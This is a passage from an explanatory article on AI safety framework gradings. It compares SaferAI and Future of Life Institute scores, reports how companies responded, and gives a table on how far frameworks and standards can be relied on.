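The low scores depend heavily on the scale. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Nearly half of the marks are for things that none of the twelve companies did, such as stating in numbers how much risk is acceptable. That may be a fair criticism of the whole industry, but a score of 35% is about two-thirds of the most a company could have scored by copying its competitors.

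The two methods can also rank companies differently. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Meta's framework 22% and Google DeepMind's 20%, while the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. A company can write a fairly thorough document and do little else, or do a lot of safety work that its framework barely mentions.

The companies' replies to the December grades hardly addressed the criteria. Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would keep improving its safety work as its models advanced, and xAI sent an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Google DeepMind had made a more useful objection in July, telling the Guardian that the ratings didn't take all of its safety work into account. This is a fair objection to a grade for a company's conduct, since outsiders can mostly score only what the company makes public. But it is a poor defence of a framework, because the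 company hasn't committed itself to safety work that the framework leaves out.

The graders have interests too. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, so low grades support its argument. SaferAI promotes the kind of risk management that scores highly under its criteria. Both published their criteria, so a reader can check individual scores against the company's own document, which is the best way to use the gradings. A buyer who wants to know whether a developer has said when it would pause should look up that criterion and then read the relevant clause, because the overall grade doesn't show this.

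### How far to rely on it

The last decision depends on the consequences if the framework is wrong. Someone who borrows an idea from it can drop that idea the next day. A company that writes the framework into a five-year contract is stuck with its mistakes, and one that submits the wrong document to a regulator may face a fine.

By that measure, SAFE is good enough for an internal trial. A company could also copy its deadlines into a supplier contract if the contract includes their full wording and specifies when the period starts. The company shouldn't treat a confidential report to SAFE as meeting a legal duty to report, because the draft doesn't change regulators' rights.

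| Use | Evidence to ask for | Not enough by itself | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of ideas | A readable text with a date and known authors | A famous name | A company's own safety framework |
| Internal trial | Clear requirements, known objections, and a way to stop without harm | A perfect score on the authors' own tests | SAFE's evidence list, or Bhardwaj's contracts on a low-risk agent |
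| Contract requirement | A fixed version, requirements that both sides can test, and use by people who didn't write it | Membership lists, download counts or an overall grade | SPDX 3.0.1, with the required fields named |
| Proof of legal compliance | A law or regulator that accepts the document for that duty | Peer review, an ISO number or wide use | EN 18286 for Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which gives a presumption that a regulator can challenge |
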